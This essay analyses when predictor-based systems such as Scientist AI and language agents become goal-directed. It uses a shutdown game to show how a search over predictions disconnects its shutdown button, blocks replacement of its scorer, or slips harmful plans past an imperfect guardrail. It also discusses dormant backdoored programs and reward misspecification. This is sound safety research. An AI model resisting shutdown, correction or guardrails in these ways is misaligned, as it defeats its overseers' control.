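Scientist AI would predict that a player in the shutdown game always finishes after disconnecting the button, and finishes 99% of the time otherwise. Neither prediction is an attempt to influence anything. But a program of a few lines could get both predictions, choose the action with the higher average score and carry it out. That program would disconnect the button in every game. Scientist AI's designers acknowledge this route, in which a user repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answers and feeds the new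 observations back in.

The same difficulty applies to *Using predictors in corrigible systems*. An outer search doesn't change the model's probabilities, so a model can meet the post's strict definition of a predictor and still supply the forecasts for a program that resists shutdown.

Scientist AI's designers propose a guardrail, a second copy of the system that estimates how likely an answer is to cause harm and blocks the answer if that probability exceeds a set threshold. The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the system it checks, and reliable enough to withstand a search over many plans. If it misses one harmful plan in 1,000, and the search finds 10,000 harmful plans that score higher than any safe one, about ten will get past it and the program will choose the highest-scoring of those. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a goal that conflicts with a safety rule can push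 a system towards loopholes in the rule, and they call for laws and international agreements alongside the technical measures.

Even without a search, a predictor can affect the world through the people who act on its answers. An election forecast may change how people vote, and several different forecasts might each come true if published. Training a predictor for long-run accuracy would be worse, because it could reward the predictor for making the world more predictable. Scientist AI is therefore trained on fixed data. Users can also ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

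A further safeguard is to use queries that have only one correct answer, so that only the evidence can determine the output. This fails if the query assumes something impossible, because Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero and any answer satisfies the training objective equally well. A request for a score to which the model assigns zero probability is such a query, which is another reason to distrust conditioning on unprecedented returns.

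Scientist AI's designers think a theory inside it is unlikely to contain a hidden goal, because simpler theories start with more weight. Ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing a goal cut a theory's starting weight by a factor of 1,024. A network with limited computing power would also predict less accurately if it used some of that power to plan how to pursue a hidden goal. Both arguments are weaker against the programs in Cohen and colleagues' theorem about KL penalties, which behave normally until some unprecedented event. The extra bits reduce such a program's weight only once, and it needn't do any planning before the event, so its predictions until then don't suffer. Bengio and Cohen worked on both papers, and the Scientist AI proposal calls for more research on this threat.

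### A goal written in plain English

Scientist AI is meant to remove the goal, whereas *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, a 2023 paper by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, argues for keeping it where people can read it. In the paper, a language agent is a language model combined with files of ordinary sentences, some of which serve as the agent's beliefs and others as its goals or plans. A program passes the relevant sentences to the model, which writes the next plan. The program also adds new observations to the files.

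Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. Each resident has a written backstory with a job, relationships and goals. The language model rates the importance of each resident's memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a daily plan, which it can revise as things happen.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see three safety advantages in language agents. First, nobody has to turn the goal into a reward function, a step that is easy to get wrong. In one experiment, researchers wanted a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, so it learned to turn the red brick upside down. Second, a language agent should be better at telling a goal from the means to it. Agents trained by reward to open chests with keys kept collecting keys when there were far more keys than chests. Third,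 people can read a language agent's goals and plans, but they can't easily read the reasons for an action in the weights of Gato or a Decision Transformer.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an estimate by Joe Carlsmith that implies about a 10% chance that people will catastrophically lose control of human-level AI, if somebody builds it. They think language agents should lower this by roughly a factor of ten. They add that their argument doesn't depend on whether these agents have real beliefs and desires, only on whether they behave as if they did.

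One reply is that the language model inside such an agent is the same kind of system as Gato, a transformer trained to predict recorded behaviour. A prompt that describes excellent work plays the same role as a high return in a Decision Transformer, even if it contains no number. Defenders answer that the safety benefit comes from the program around the model, which determines what the stored sentences do. The drawback is that a reader then has to understand the program too. For example, a program could store every task as its opposite, so that the stored sentence "do not write a poem" leads the agent to write one.

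A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked how much of a person's beliefs and desires can be captured in text, since people also rely on knowledge they have never put into words. The commenter also asked about attacks on the underlying model, which wouldn't show up in the files.

Inchul Yum objected in 2024 that an AI system that reliably pursues the goals people give it is also more useful to people who want to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but points out that the original claim was about catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system. Those catastrophes could become less likely even if deliberate misuse becomes more likely.

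Reading the file isn't enough to predict how hard the system will pursue a goal. Suppose that in the shutdown game the file contains the sentence "Get the highest score you can." If the program carries out the first plan the model writes, it disconnects the button about as often as a person with that instruction would. If it samples 100 plans and keeps the one with the highest average return, it may well disconnect the button in most games. An inspector also has to know how many plans the program compares and what scores them.

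### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

The dispute partly depends on what counts as an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may fit a pipe well enough to block the water, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

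In their main example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this through repeated trials, it starts going left. The mouse therefore passes the test.

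A thermostat alone fails the test, because it would carry on as before if somebody changed the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues likewise treat the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts.

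The shutdown game allows the same kind of test. One change makes the supervisor press the button in half of all games. Another makes disconnecting the button end the game with a score of 0. Suppose the model is retrained on new records from players who don't know about the change and behave as before. The table gives the chance of disconnecting the button.

| System | Original game | Supervisor stops half of games | Disconnecting ends the game |
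|---|---|---|---|
| Bare predictor | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Predictor conditioned on 100 | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Predictor with a search that averages | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The bare predictor fails the test because it would adapt only if the players did, and any goal-directedness would then be theirs. The conditioned predictor does adapt, though only weakly when the supervisor becomes fifty times more likely to press. It is an agent of a sort by the informal definition, but Kenton and colleagues' proofs assume that agents choose the best available rule, and the conditioned predictor doesn't. The predictor with search meets this stricter standard because it switches from always disconnecting to never disconnecting as soon as its forecasts include the change. It can do this without retraining if the operator supplies the rules of the game directly.

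Kenton and colleagues also have a test that separates goals from means. They cut off everything that follows from an outcome and check whether the system still responds to changes in how that outcome comes about. By this test, the predicted score is the search's goal. Staying switched on is only a means, because the search would not favour disconnecting the button if the button no longer affected the score.

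Whether a system counts as an agent with a goal also depends on how an analyst divides it up. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of an actor-critic system, in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor simply takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic is trained to maximise −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, so its only aim is accuracy. An analyst who treats the critic as the only agent would conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake, because the two parts together steer towards reward, as a diagram that treats them as one agent shows.

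A predictor combined with a search has the same structure. The predictor is trained only for accuracy, and the search only compares numbers. Neither part has a goal in the outside world, but the combination can still disconnect the button in every game.

A search can be goal-directed even if it maximises predicted reward and never sees the real reward. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar proposal for a recommendation system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Its supporters hoped that the system would then have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers built the user model from records of how people responded to recommendations, its predictions would reflect how recommendations change people. If those effects were different, the predictions would change, and so would the policy. By this test, the system is influencing its users in a goal-directed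 way. The hope is more reasonable if the user model comes from some other source. That exception usually doesn't apply to a search over a sequence model, because the model learned from records of what actions led to.

### How long the goal lasts and who can change it

Two systems can both be agents by this definition and still differ greatly in how much reason they have to resist shutdown. Suppose a program earns one point a day, but each day, before it earns that point, there is a 1% chance that its supervisor presses a button that stops it permanently. Disconnecting the button beforehand loses it half a point. A search that counts only today's reward leaves the button connected, because it expects 0.99 points that way and 0.5 if it disconnects the button. A search that counts the coming year's reward disconnects the button, because it then expects 364.5 points instead of about 96.

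A search for one answer to a mathematics problem has an even shorter horizon. Its score doesn't depend on what happens to the program afterwards, so staying on wouldn't raise it. But the period that the score covers matters more than how long the program runs. If a user asks for the business plan with the highest profit over ten years, the winning plan may include steps to prevent anyone from interfering with it, even if the program stops a minute later.

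A goal can also last because something keeps restoring it. A language agent can do this with a file that adds the same statement of the goal to every prompt. A loop that feeds results back into a predictor also adds information about how far the plan has progressed. The file and the loop are both outside the model, where people can delete them. The following table shows how long a goal lasts separately from where it is stored.

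| | Goal or scorer outside the weights | Goal shaped by training the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts for one query | Tree of Thoughts solving a puzzle | A reasoning model answering a question |
| Persists | A language agent with its goal in a file | A reasoning model working for weeks on a task it has noted down |

With an external scorer, an operator can sometimes remove an incentive by changing one number. If the scorer in the shutdown game gives a stopped game 100 points instead of 0, a search that averages scores gains nothing by disconnecting the button. If disconnecting also loses half a point, the search leaves the button alone. The number has to be right, because a value above 100 would make the search favour actions that get it stopped.

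An operator can't make this repair if the preference is in the weights. Suppose reinforcement learning has raised the model's own probability of disconnecting from 1% to 90%. Without the search program, the model still disconnects in 90% of games, and conditioning on 100 makes almost no difference. The developer knows which reward the training used, but can't tell from that alone what the model now pursues or how it will behave in a different game.

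The ability to replace the scorer is also a weaker safeguard if the search plans far enough ahead. If the operator intends to install a different scorer tomorrow, the current scorer will probably rate a plan that blocks the replacement above any future in which the program works towards something else. This gives the search the same incentive as the supervisor's button did, as long as its forecasts cover the operator's plans and its available actions include some way to interfere. A coding agent with access to the files that contain its own scorer might be able to interfere, but a program that only rearranges four numbers to make 24 cannot.
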